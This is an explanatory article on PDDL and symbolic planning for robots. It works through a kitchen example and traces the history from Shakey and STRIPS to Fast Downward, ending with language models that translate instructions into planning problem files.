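# PDDL and other symbolic planning languages between language models and robots

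## How PDDL describes a task

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal notation for planning tasks. The user specifies which facts can hold in a small world, which actions can change them, which facts hold at the start and which should hold at the end. A separate program, called a planner, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the end. PDDL dates from 1998, when the committee of a planning competition needed one notation for all entrants, and planners still use it.

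Researchers took a fresh interest in PDDL once language models could write it. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues, which in practice lets it follow instructions and produce code. A vision-language model also takes images as input. If someone told such a model to "put the soup away in the fridge", the model could translate the sentence into PDDL, a planner could find the steps, and an embodied agent could carry them out. An embodied agent is a robot or simulated body that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space. Each of these stages depends on what the PDDL task includes and what it leaves out.

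### States, actions and goals

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) defines a classical planning problem as a triple (Σ, s₀, S_g). Σ is a state-transition system consisting of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function γ. Given a state and an action, γ gives the next state, and it has no value if the action is impossible in that state. The initial state is s₀, and S_g is the set of states that count as success.

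PDDL builds its states out of facts. "The soup is on the counter" is a fact, and a state is the set of all facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it deletes, del(*a*), and the facts it adds, add(*a*). The action is possible in a state only if every one of its preconditions holds there. It then produces

new state = (old state − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

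A fact that an action neither adds nor deletes keeps its value, so nobody has to write down that opening the fridge leaves the soup where it is. Deletion comes before addition, so a fact that an action both deletes and adds ends up true.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before the action is applied and the last state is a goal state.

Classical planning makes four simplifying assumptions. Nothing changes unless the actor acts, every action has exactly one outcome, the actor always knows the current state, and time is represented only as the order of the steps. In a real kitchen, all four eventually fail, because somebody else shuts the fridge, the can slips, the milk hides what is behind it, and the door takes three seconds to swing. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few real environments, if any, meet all the assumptions. They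 defend the model because it is much simpler to build and use than the alternatives, and because its errors may be acceptable if they are rare and mild.

The assumptions also make actions abstract. In the textbook's example, one symbolic action, open-door, turns a closed door into an open one. To do this, a robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it, pull while backing away, monitor the motion and let go. Roboticists call a low-level controller that carries out one symbolic action a skill. PDDL describes only what must be true before the skill runs and what is true after it.

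### The kitchen in two files

Take a robot with a single gripper, a can of soup on the counter, and a closed fridge. The instruction is "put the soup away in the fridge". A PDDL version needs two files. The domain file holds whatever is true of every problem of this kind:

```
(define (domain kitchen)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types item place - object
          container - place)
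  (:predicates (at ?i - item ?p - place)
               (holding ?i - item)
               (hand-empty)
               (is-open ?p - place))

  (:action open-door
    :parameters (?c - container)
    :precondition (hand-empty)
    :effect (is-open ?c))

  (:action close-door
    :parameters (?c - container)
    :precondition (hand-empty)
    :effect (not (is-open ?c)))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
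    :precondition (and (hand-empty) (at ?i ?p) (is-open ?p))
    :effect (and (holding ?i)
                 (not (at ?i ?p))
                 (not (hand-empty))))

  (:action put
    :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (holding ?i) (is-open ?p))
    :effect (and (at ?i ?p)
                 (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding ?i)))))
```

The problem file holds one case:

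```
(define (problem put-soup-away)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects soup - item
            counter - place
            fridge - container)
  (:init (at soup counter) (hand-empty) (is-open counter))
  (:goal (and (at soup fridge) (not (is-open fridge)))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. `(at ?i ?p)` is a predicate, a pattern that is neither true nor false until its variables are replaced with objects, as in the fact `(at soup counter)`. Actions are templates too, and filling in the variables of `pick` gives `(pick soup counter)` and `(pick soup fridge)`. With these three objects, the four action templates yield six concrete actions. PDDL has no separate list of deletions, so an effect that deletes a fact begins with `not`. The `:requirements` line lists the language features a planner must support, here types and the negated condition in the goal.

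`pick` and `put` both require the place to be open, so the problem file has to include `(is-open counter)` even though a counter has no door. `open-door` and `close-door` accept only objects of type `container`, and the fridge is the only container among the three objects, so the robot cannot try to shut the counter.

The names in PDDL files are arbitrary to a planner. Patrik Haslum stresses in his guide, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, that predicates have no intrinsic meaning, apart from the built-in equality sign. A predicate gets its meaning from how the actions change it and which of its instances are true at the start. If `at` were renamed `p1` throughout both files, a planner would find the same plan. Nothing in either file connects `soup` to a particular can, and PDDL does not cover predicate grounding, the job of deciding from a camera image whether `(at soup counter)`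 is true.

The first manual for the language, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes its purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain. The committee deliberately left out what it called advice, meaning hints about which actions suit which goals. The kitchen file therefore doesn't suggest opening a fridge before picking something up, and the planner has to find that step by searching.

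PDDL can also express more complex physical effects than the kitchen example needs. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves its contents. A single action expresses this with an effect that ranges over all objects but applies only to those inside the briefcase. A robot carrying a tray of bowls would need the same kind of effect.

Splitting a task into two files saves work, because one domain file serves any number of problems. It also lets a language model write the two files separately. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey of about 80 papers, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) distinguish systems in which a language model produces the plan from systems in which it writes the files and a planner produces the plan. They find domain files harder to produce than problem files. A common method for producing problem files is to put in-context examples in the model's prompt, such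 as the instruction "put the milk in the cupboard" together with its finished problem file. The model picks up the format from these examples without further training.

### What the files leave unsaid is false

The initial state of the kitchen lists three facts. PDDL treats the three other possible facts, `(at soup fridge)`, `(holding soup)` and `(is-open fridge)`, as false because of the closed-world assumption, which makes any fact that the initial state does not list false. Ghallab and colleagues' 1998 manual includes a requirement flag, `:open-world`, that turns this assumption off, but the kitchen file does not use it and classical planners assume a closed world.

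The closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the initial state is false, keeps problem files short. In a kitchen with ten items and five places, at most ten of the fifty possible `at` facts are true at once, and the file can leave out the rest. But this also means the file can't distinguish false facts from unknown ones. If the robot has never looked at the fridge and the file doesn't list the door as open, the planner treats it as closed. Similarly, if there is milk in the kitchen but the file doesn't declare it as an object, the planner plans as if there were no milk.

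Omitting one fact from the problem file can make a task impossible to plan. For example, a writer could easily forget `(is-open counter)`, because people do not think of counters as open. The robot must have that fact to pick up the soup, and no action in the domain opens a counter. The planner would therefore find no solution, even though the soup is within the robot's reach.

### Four steps, one state at a time

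With the files as written, four actions reach the goal.

| Action | Deletes | Adds | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | (at soup counter), (hand-empty), (is-open counter) |
| (open-door fridge) | nothing | (is-open fridge) | (at soup counter), (hand-empty), (is-open counter), (is-open fridge) |
| (pick soup counter) | (at soup counter), (hand-empty) | (holding soup) | (holding soup), (is-open counter), (is-open fridge) |
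| (put soup fridge) | (holding soup) | (at soup fridge), (hand-empty) | (at soup fridge), (hand-empty), (is-open counter), (is-open fridge) |
| (close-door fridge) | (is-open fridge) | nothing | (at soup fridge), (hand-empty), (is-open counter) |

The last state contains `(at soup fridge)` and does not contain `(is-open fridge)`, so it meets the goal. Each row follows from the one above by the update rule alone, so a validator (a program that checks plans) can check a plan with little computation, in one pass through the list.

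If the robot picks up the soup first, as a person might, the state becomes `(holding soup)`, `(is-open counter)`. The robot can't open the fridge, because `open-door` requires an empty hand, and `(put soup fridge)` requires the fridge to be open. Of the six concrete actions, only `(put soup counter)` is possible, and it returns the robot to the starting state. From there it can finish in four more steps, for a total of six instead of four.

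The first move's preconditions hold, and the soup has to leave the counter at some point. The move is a problem only because two actions interact through the fact `(hand-empty)`. Planning consists mostly of tracking such interactions.

### How the number of states grows

Six facts, each true or false, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Most are impossible, such as the soup being on the counter and in the fridge at once. No rule has to forbid these, because the actions never produce them from the starting state. The robot can reach exactly six states, since the soup can be in three places (on the counter, in the hand or in the fridge) and the fridge door can be open or shut.

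With *n* items and *p* places, there are *n* × *p* facts of the form `at`, *n* of the form `holding`, *p* of the form `is-open`, and one `hand-empty`. The total is (*n* + 1)(*p* + 1). Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. In the table below, every place except the counter has a door.

| Items | Places | Facts | Combinations | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 64 | 6 |
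| 2 | 2 | 9 | 512 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 30 | about 1.07 billion | 18,432 |
| 10 | 5 | 66 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ | 468,750,000 |

A modest kitchen with ten items and five places already has hundreds of millions of reachable states. Listing them all and looking for a path is still possible at this size, but not in a much larger kitchen.

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for tasks with all the objects filled in. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the task, and no known method is fast on every case. Part of the reason is that the shortest plan can be very long. In some families of tasks, built as a chain of variables with three values each, its length grows exponentially with the length of the chain. These are worst cases, and the kitchen task is easy at any size, because a robot can open every door, carry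 the items over one by one, and close the doors again.

### What a planner does with the files

A classical planner takes a domain file and a problem file and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The best-known one is Fast Downward. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes its three phases.

The first phase, translation, fills in the objects and looks for groups of facts of which only one can be true at a time. `(at soup counter)`, `(at soup fridge)` and `(holding soup)` form such a group and can become a single variable, the soup's location, with three values. The second phase, knowledge compilation, works out how each variable can change and what each change depends on. The soup can go from counter to hand and from hand to fridge, and the second move requires the fridge door to be open. The third phase is a forward search, which starts from the initial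 state, applies the possible actions, and continues from whichever resulting state seems most promising.

"Promising" means a low score from a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. A standard way to estimate this distance is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. If "closed" is treated as a separate fact about the fridge, the easier version of the kitchen problem takes three more actions after either possible first move. After `(open-door fridge)`, the robot picks up the soup, puts it in the fridge and closes the door. After `(pick soup counter)`, it puts the soup on the counter to free its hand, opens the fridge and puts the soup in the fridge. The second sequence works only because, in the easier version, the robot is still holding the soup after putting it down and the fridge still counts as closed after it opens. The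 true distances are three and five, so the heuristic gives a good move and a wasted one the same score.

Fast Downward's own heuristic makes a different simplification. It breaks the problem down by the dependencies between variables and ignores some preconditions where those dependencies form a cycle. The kitchen has such a cycle: moving the soup into the fridge depends on the door, the door depends on an empty hand, and the hand depends on the soup. Helmert points out that a poor decomposition only makes the estimate worse. The search still applies the actions with all their preconditions, so a bad estimate slows it down but does not produce a wrong plan.

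Planners support different parts of PDDL. According to its documentation, Fast Downward handles negated conditions, effects that depend on circumstances, and actions with costs, but not numerical planning (such as tracking how many eggs are left) or actions with durations. The numerical planner *Count Downward* builds on an offshoot of Fast Downward and took part in the 2026 International Planning Competition.

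### Soundness and completeness

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In a finite state space, a complete search that avoids cycles also stops when there is no plan, which proves that the task is unsolvable. In the version of the kitchen without `(is-open counter)`, the only possible actions are opening and closing the fridge, so the search visits two states and stops without finding a plan.

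Completeness depends on the search method. Breadth-first search, which tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans and so on, is complete and returns a shortest plan, which in the soup problem has four steps. A greedy search that always follows the best-looking move and never backtracks is not complete. Given the tie above, it might pick up the soup first, reach a state where the only move leads back to the start, and stop without a plan. Greedy best-first search, which planners use far more often, keeps a list of the moves it passed over, so it would go back and try opening the fridge first.

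A planner may find no plan because the task is unsolvable or because its search failed, and Fast Downward's developers proposed separate exit codes for the two cases in 2013. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists 11 for a task that is provably unsolvable and 12 for a search that ended without finding a solution. Codes 22 and 23 mean that the planner ran out of memory or time, respectively, which is how a search that is complete in theory can fail in practice.

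Both guarantees are relative to the files. If the problem file lacks the goal `(not (is-open fridge))`, a sound planner can return a valid three-step plan that leaves the fridge open. The instruction never mentioned the door. A person knows that putting food away includes closing it, but somebody has to write that knowledge in PDDL. If the `pick` action lacks the precondition `(hand-empty)`, a sound planner may have the robot take the milk while holding the soup. Completeness has the same limit. A person with soup in one hand can open the fridge with the other hand or an elbow, but a planner cannot find such a plan in a domain where opening a door requires the robot's only hand to be empty.

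Errors in the initial state are harder to spot, because the plan can look sensible. If the soup is actually in the cupboard, the four steps above will fail, even though they are valid according to the files. Ghallab and colleagues' textbook gives a simple procedure for running a plan that catches some of these errors. Before each action, the robot observes the current state and stops with a failure if the action's preconditions do not hold. With this check, the robot would open the fridge, look for the soup on the counter, and stop, provided its sensors can detect that the counter is empty.

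## Hand-written task models in robots before language models

People wrote task descriptions much like the two kitchen files decades before PDDL existed. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. Shakey had no arm, so it rearranged its surroundings by pushing boxes. A large computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot as the first system to integrate AI software with physical hardware.

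### Operators in STRIPS

Shakey's planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). For every routine the robot could run, the researchers wrote an operator with a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, the same three parts that define an action in the kitchen domain.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints a small STRIPS example. Shakey is in room R1, a box is in the next room, R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS tries to prove that the goal already holds, and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would supply the missing fact and finds `PUSHTHRU`, which pushes a box through a door. `PUSHTHRU` requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so that becomes a subgoal. `GOTHRU`, which takes the robot through a door, achieves the subgoal, and its preconditions hold at the start. The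 plan is to go through the door to R2 and push the box into R1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal, whereas Fast Downward searches forwards from the initial state.

STRIPS checked preconditions with a theorem prover, so Shakey's world model could contain any statement in first-order logic, including one that placed a box in one of two rooms without specifying which. A PDDL initial state is only a list of facts, so the kitchen problem file cannot represent that the soup is in either the cupboard or the fridge.

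### The frame problem

Before STRIPS, Cordell Green built a planner that expressed the results of actions as logical statements and treated the whole task as one theorem to prove. This approach ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action changes without also having to state everything it leaves unchanged. Logic alone does not rule out that moving a box changes its colour, so someone has to add a frame axiom stating that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number of such axioms at almost *M* × *N* for *M* actions and *N* properties, because most actions do not affect most properties.

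The kitchen domain has four action templates and four predicates. Opening or closing a door does not affect `at`, `holding` or `hand-empty`, and picking something up or putting it down does not affect `is-open`. These facts alone require eight frame axioms, and others would have to state that opening the fridge leaves the cupboard shut. A planner like Green's would also have to use these axioms in its proofs to show after each step that the soup had not moved.

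Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier note on STRIPS, dealt with this by assuming that whatever an operator does not mention stays the same, a convention PDDL later inherited. Updating the model then means editing a list and requires no proof.

The convention works only if the operator's author remembers every effect, including indirect ones. If a robot moves a cup with a spoon resting in it, the spoon moves too, but a rule that mentions only the cup leaves the spoon's old position in the model. The SRI team met this problem with facts such as "box 1 is next to box 2", which follow from the boxes' positions. They divided predicates into primitive ones, which the actions had to keep up to date, and derived ones. Each derived fact carried a list of the primitive facts it depended on, and the system discarded it if any of those was removed.

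### What later versions of PDDL could state

By the late 1990s many planners used STRIPS-style rules, but their different notations made them hard to compare. PDDL, which a committee chaired by Drew McDermott wrote for the 1998 competition, gave them a common notation. Ghallab and colleagues expected few planners to handle the whole language, so domain files carry a `:requirements` line. *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* (McDermott, 2000) reports that five planners competed, all on STRIPS problems with slight extensions, and that an attempt to find domains for other kinds of planning failed because of technical and organisational problems.

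The 2000 competition, with 15 entrants, used a smaller subset of the language. Later competitions added features one group at a time, according to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers* page. Each row of the table gives a fact about the kitchen that the current `kitchen` domain cannot express.

| Version | Year | What it added | Kitchen fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL2.1 | 2002 | Numbers | Two eggs are left, and an omelette uses both |
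| PDDL2.1 | 2002 | Actions with durations | Heating the soup takes four minutes |
| PDDL2.2 | 2004 | Derived predicates | The spoon is on the counter because it is in a bowl that is on the counter |
| PDDL2.2 | 2004 | Facts that change at a set time | The shop delivers the milk at nine o'clock |
| PPDDL | 2004 | Probabilities | One grasp in twenty drops the can |
| PDDL3.0 | 2006 | Constraints on the whole plan | The raw chicken must never touch the bread board |
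| PDDL3.0 | 2006 | Preferences | The soup should go on the top shelf if possible |
| PDDL+ | 2006 | Processes that run by themselves | The milk gets warmer for as long as the fridge is open |
| PDDL3.1 | 2008 | Functions whose values are objects | The soup has exactly one location |

Unlike a goal, a preference is something a plan can ignore and still be valid, though the plan then gets a worse score. The feature in the last row adds convenience more than expressive power, since the effects in the kitchen domain already keep the can from being in two places. A function from items to locations guarantees this because it can have only one value for each item.

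Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, introduced durations. With a new type of place, `burner`, and two new predicates, heating the soup becomes:

```
(:durative-action heat
  :parameters (?i - item ?b - burner)
  :duration (= ?duration 4)
  :condition (and (over all (at ?i ?b))
                  (over all (is-lit ?b)))
  :effect (at end (hot ?i)))
```

A durative action's conditions can apply at the start, at the end or throughout, and its effects can happen at the start or the end. This scheme doesn't fit a dishwasher that needs the water supply for only the first ten minutes of an hour-long cycle. Fox and Long proposed breaking such an action into a series of smaller ones. In *The Case for Durative Actions*, Smith (2003) objected that the planner must then do extra work to connect the pieces. Smith traced the limitation to Fox and Long's view that actions are really instantaneous and merely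 start and stop processes.

Every extension also narrows the choice of planners. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that most planners support only the STRIPS part of the language or a little more. Anyone modelling a kitchen therefore has to decide whether representing durations, such as four minutes of heating, is worth losing the use of most available planners.

### PDDL on robots and in simulators

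A planner returns a list of symbolic actions, which other software must turn into motion. *ROSPlan* (Cashmore, Fox and colleagues, 2015) does this for robots that run the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software. It keeps a knowledge base of current facts, generates the problem file from it, calls a planner and sends each action in the plan to the program that carries it out. If the facts change in a way that breaks the plan, it plans again. The user still has to write the domain file, the skill behind each action and the code that turns sensor readings into facts. A later section covers task and motion planning, in which robots choose grasps and paths along with the symbolic steps.

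Simulators made PDDL useful for producing training data. ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks that Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues published in 2020, contains 8,055 expert demonstrations in simulated rooms. The researchers wrote goals for seven types of task, and a planner with full access to the simulator's state produced the demonstrations. Crowdworkers then watched them and wrote 25,743 English descriptions. Every instruction in ALFRED therefore describes a task that the hand-written domain could already express, so success on these instructions is weak evidence that a system can handle what an untrained user might ask for.

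BEHAVIOR, a benchmark that Srivastava, Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, defines activities in the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), a notation modelled on PDDL. Like a PDDL problem file, a BDDL activity has objects, an initial state and a goal. It has no actions with preconditions and effects, because the simulator's physics determines what happens when the agent acts. The goal for putting away groceries might require every can to be inside a fridge, which the simulator checks. A later version of the benchmark has 1,000 activities. Crowdworkers defined the first 100 with a visual editor, which suggests that people without training in planning can write goals. It doesn't show whether they could also write actions, which Tantakoun and colleagues found harder for language models.

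### The work of writing a domain

Few accounts give the hours spent writing a domain, so the files are the best evidence of the effort. Shakey's model for its main experiments covered seven rooms, eight doors and three boxes in 170 axioms. The researchers entered the coordinates of walls, doorways and visual landmarks. Each door needed two facts for the rooms it joined, one in each direction, and two more to record that it was unblocked from each side. These facts made up 32 of the 170 axioms.

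Writing the operators also took care. `BLOCK`, which pushes a box in front of a door, has five preconditions, six patterns of facts to delete and two facts to add. Three of the six patterns concern what the robot or the box was next to before the push. If the author had forgotten one of them, the model would still show the box beside an object it had left behind, and a later plan could fail for a reason unrelated to blocking doors.

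Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2007 that planning research had neglected the effort of writing a domain by assuming that a complete and correct one would be available, and he proposed planners that could work with incomplete domains. The competitions contributed to this neglect by giving every entrant finished domain files, so their results showed how well programs searched but little about how hard the files had been to write.

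### From English to plans before large language models

Shakey could take typed English commands. *Talking with a Robot in English* (Coles, 1969) describes ENGROB, which had a syntax analyser, a semantic interpreter, a model of the robot's environment and a theorem prover. In one experiment, ENGROB converted the command "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK" into the goal `BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2)`. Five operators would achieve it: approach a door, go through it, approach a second door, go through that, and block the third. Recent systems divide the work in the same way when a language model writes the goal and a planner finds the steps. However, the English command was already close to the formula, and the user had to know the system's name for the door.

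Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from the same period, held typed conversations about coloured blocks and a robot arm. *SHRDLU the Robot* points out that both were simulated. *Natural-language interface for an instructable robot* (Maas and Suppes, 1985) describes a system that used a hand-written grammar to translate English into an operator language. The system carried out imperative sentences as actions and checked whether declarative ones were true. These programs could handle only the words and sentence patterns that their programmers had provided for.

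Later researchers replaced the hand-written grammar with a learned one. In 2013, Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues trained a semantic parser, a program that maps a sentence to a formal expression, on English route instructions paired with programs in a robot control language. The parser could handle more varied wording, but people had to write the training pairs and design the target language.

Other work learned about actions from text. In *Learning High-Level Planning from Text* (2012), Branavan, Kushman and colleagues used documents about the game Minecraft to learn which things are preconditions for others, for example that getting stone requires a pickaxe. Their system learned from whether its plans succeeded, without labelled examples. It completed 80% of planning tasks, compared with 69% for a strong baseline that did not read the text. The system improved by learning which subgoals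 to aim for, but its low-level planner still used a hand-written domain.

### Brooks's objection and the planners' reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected planning with hand-written task models. In his 1990 essay *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he wrote that "the world is its own best model". A stored model omits details and goes out of date, so he thought a robot should sense the world often instead of reasoning over a description of it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he added that researchers did the hard part themselves when they reduced a messy scene to a few symbols, and left the planner only the rest.

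Shakey's builders had planned to use existing vision techniques, but they found very little that worked and had to develop their own. They painted the boxes in uniform colours, avoided markings on the floor and controlled the lighting to eliminate most shadows. Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that even on a very good day, it took hours to form and carry out a plan. By contrast, Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans without a central model of the building.

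Builders of planners had two main replies. One was that a robot can have a model and still check the world. Shakey's execution program, PLANEX, stored the facts that the remaining steps depended on at each point in a plan. After each action it looked for the latest point whose required facts all held, and continued from there. In the kitchen, such a robot would skip `(open-door fridge)` if somebody had already opened the fridge, and would open it again if somebody shut it before the robot picked up the soup. If there was no such point, PLANEX called STRIPS to plan again. Later robots kept this layered design, as did software that controlled a spacecraft.

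The other reply was that sensing reveals only the present. In a 1991 response to Brooks, David Kirsh argued that much human activity depends on anticipating things that are not there to be perceived. A camera pointed at the counter can't show that picking up the soup first will take two extra steps. A robot without a model could follow a rule to open the fridge first, but someone would have to write that rule, and others for different goals and situations. In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg had made a related argument against systems that store a reaction for every possible situation, which was that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of facts.

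I think the planning researchers' replies answer the objection about stale models better than the one about abstraction. PLANEX could detect when a fact the plan relied on had become false, but only if the model included that fact. The SRI researchers had chosen the predicates and arranged the rooms so that those predicates were enough.

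## Translating an instruction into a problem file

The simplest way to connect a language model to a planner is for people to write the domain file and the model to write a problem file for each request. The domain file defines what the robot can do, so the model only has to work out which existing names fit the request, which facts hold now, and what the speaker wants.

### LLM+P, step by step

An early and much-cited version of this arrangement comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*. It has four steps:

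1. A person supplies the domain file and one small worked example (an English description with its problem file).
2. The system puts the example into a prompt, adds an English description of the new problem, and asks the model for the problem file.
3. Fast Downward takes the model's problem file and the person's domain file and searches for a plan.
4. The model turns the plan back into English, or the system passes the actions to a robot.

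In the kitchen domain, a worked example about putting milk in the cupboard would include `(is-open counter)`. No ordinary English description would mention this, but the model could copy it from the example into the problem file for the soup. The example therefore shows the model the domain author's conventions as well as the syntax.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in 2023 with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from planning competitions. They first used a search that guarantees an optimal plan, with a 200-second limit. When it ran out of time, they also tried a faster search without that guarantee. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to write plans directly, again with a worked example. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

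| Domain | Task | GPT-4 alone, cheapest plan | GPT-4 alone, any correct plan | LLM+P, cheapest plan | LLM+P, faster search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restacking blocks | 15 | 30 | 90 | – |
| Grippers | Carrying objects between rooms | 35 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| Storage | Moving crates with hoists | 0 | 25 | 85 | – |
| Barman | Mixing cocktails | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Termes | Building towers | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
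| Tyreworld | Changing tyres | 15 | 15 | 10 | 90 |
| Floortile | Painting tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

GPT-4's own plans mostly failed because they ignored preconditions. In one Blocksworld plan, it put a block on top of another that already had a block on it. In Barman and Tyreworld, tasks failed instead because the search for an optimal plan ran out of time. Nearly all the problem files were usable, since a faster search found plans for 100% of the Barman tasks and 90% of the Tyreworld tasks.

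Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot with one gripper. The user asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can from the side table. The description included the distances, and the problem file set total cost as the quantity to minimise. In the resulting plan, the robot carried the bottle to the side table, put it down, threw the can away, and then took the bottle on to the pantry, at a cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. Both plans would have completed the task, so this single demonstration is evidence that the method is more efficient, but not that it is more reliable.

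### Missing and invented facts

Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no task in any domain. In one Blocksworld case from Liu and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 wrote the fact `(empty)`, although the domain's predicate was `arm-empty`, and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The prompt contained neither an example nor the domain file, so even a person would have had to guess the predicate's name.

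With the example, most of the remaining failures came from missing initial facts. In Floortile, GPT-4 omitted facts about which tiles were connected, so the robots could not reach some tiles and no plan existed.

The kitchen problem is just as fragile. The other two initial facts are as essential as `(is-open counter)`. Without `(at soup counter)`, the soup has no location, and without `(hand-empty)`, the robot cannot carry out any action.

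An extra fact can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the model lists `(is-open fridge)` while the fridge is shut. The planner returns a valid three-step plan to pick up the soup, put it in the fridge and close the door, and the robot pushes the can against the closed door. A missing fact is usually easier to notice because no action in the kitchen domain requires a fact to be false, so omitting one can only rule out plans.

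Goals that require a fact to be false are an exception. If the soup were already in the fridge and the door were open, but the file omitted `(is-open fridge)`, the goal would appear to be met. The planner would return an empty plan, and the door would stay open.

A failed search often points to a missing fact, so some systems send the result back to the model. In *BiPOP* (2026), a planning system for two-armed robots, a language model writes the initial state from a description of a camera image and the goal from the instruction. If the planner finds no plan, the model revises the state or the goal. But the failure does not show which fact is wrong, and the model can also make the problem solvable by weakening the goal. If it dropped `(at soup fridge)` from the kitchen goal, the only remaining condition would be a closed door, which is already true, so the planner would have nothing to do.

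### Newer models on full descriptions

Progress after GPT-4 was uneven for a while. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 English descriptions from Planetarium, a benchmark that pairs descriptions with reference problem files. Each model received a domain file and a description, without a worked example. Most models wrote files that a planner could read, but the best one, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the meaning of the reference file only about 32% of the time.

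Current models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, also put the domain file in the prompt and let the model repair its file up to twice, using error reports from several checks. In Blocksworld, Gripper and Floortile, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced files equivalent to the reference in 93% to 100% of cases, and Opus 4.7 reached 100% without a worked example. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached only 27% on the Planetarium descriptions without an example and 42% with one. Its failures often came from errors in the initial state, which in Gripper included where the balls were and which grippers were free.

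A worked example can still help a model follow a domain's conventions. On depot, logistics and satellite problems, GPT-5.5 reproduced the reference file's facts in 67% of cases without an example and 98% with one. Opus 4.7 improved only from 61% to 67%. The comparison allowed different object names but no other differences, so a file that failed it could still have described the task correctly.

These scores come from descriptions that state nearly everything the problem file needs. Rosa and colleagues generated many of these descriptions by applying sentence templates to the reference files, so the English contained the facts the model had to write down. Someone who says "put the soup away in the fridge" mentions none of the three initial facts. The results are good evidence that current models can translate a complete description in a simple domain, but weaker evidence that they can translate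 ordinary requests.

### Translating only the goal

If a map, a simulator or a game already holds the objects and the initial state, the model only has to write the goal. *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two variants of GPT-3.5, on Blocksworld and on household scenes adapted from the ALFRED benchmark. The household instructions ranged from fully explicit to very vague. In the table, the "loose" score counts a goal as correct if it contains everything it should, and the "strict" score also requires that it contain nothing unnecessary.

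| What the instruction leaves to the model | Example | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Put a sliced apple on the plate | 100% | 100% |
| Matching a synonym | "Couch" for an object named `Sofa1` | 100% | 100% |
| Counting to two | Move the keychain to the box with two books | 96% | 96% |
| Counting to three | Move the keychain to the box with three books | 74% | 74% |
| Following a chain of containers | Put the keychain on the sofa with the book, which is in a box on that sofa | 59% | 59% |
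| Choosing the objects | Set the table for two | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing the place | Put the ice cream where it belongs | 80% | 75% |
| Choosing nearly everything | Prepare a meal | 90% | 60% |
| Choosing nearly everything | Clean up the kitchen | 90% | 35% |

Each of the last four rows is based on only 20 trials, and each of the others on 100. Even so, vagueness was not the main obstacle. Setting a table for two requires knowing what people put on tables, which is common in text, while finding the box with three books requires checking the initial state and counting. With "clean up the kitchen", the model usually included what was needed but added unnecessary facts, which a planner would then also achieve.

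The word order of an explicit instruction also mattered. When Xie and colleagues listed the blocks of a stack in one sentence, sometimes from bottom to top and sometimes from top to bottom, strict accuracy fell from 99% to 52% because the model got the order wrong in the top-to-bottom version.

A description such as "the box with three books" raises a problem that would remain even if the model could count perfectly. The speaker is describing the world as it is now, but a PDDL goal describes the world when the robot has finished. Suppose the milk is in the fridge, the soup is on the counter, and someone says "put the soup where the milk is". A literal translation would be:

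```
(:goal (exists (?p - place)
         (and (at soup ?p) (at milk ?p))))
```

If the goal only requires the soup and the milk to be in the same place, the planner can satisfy it by moving the milk to the counter, which takes as many steps as moving the soup to the fridge. The translator has to look up where the milk is and write `(at soup fridge)`. Xie and colleagues saw a similar error when they asked for one book next to another. The model wrote a goal that moved both books unless it was told not to move the second.

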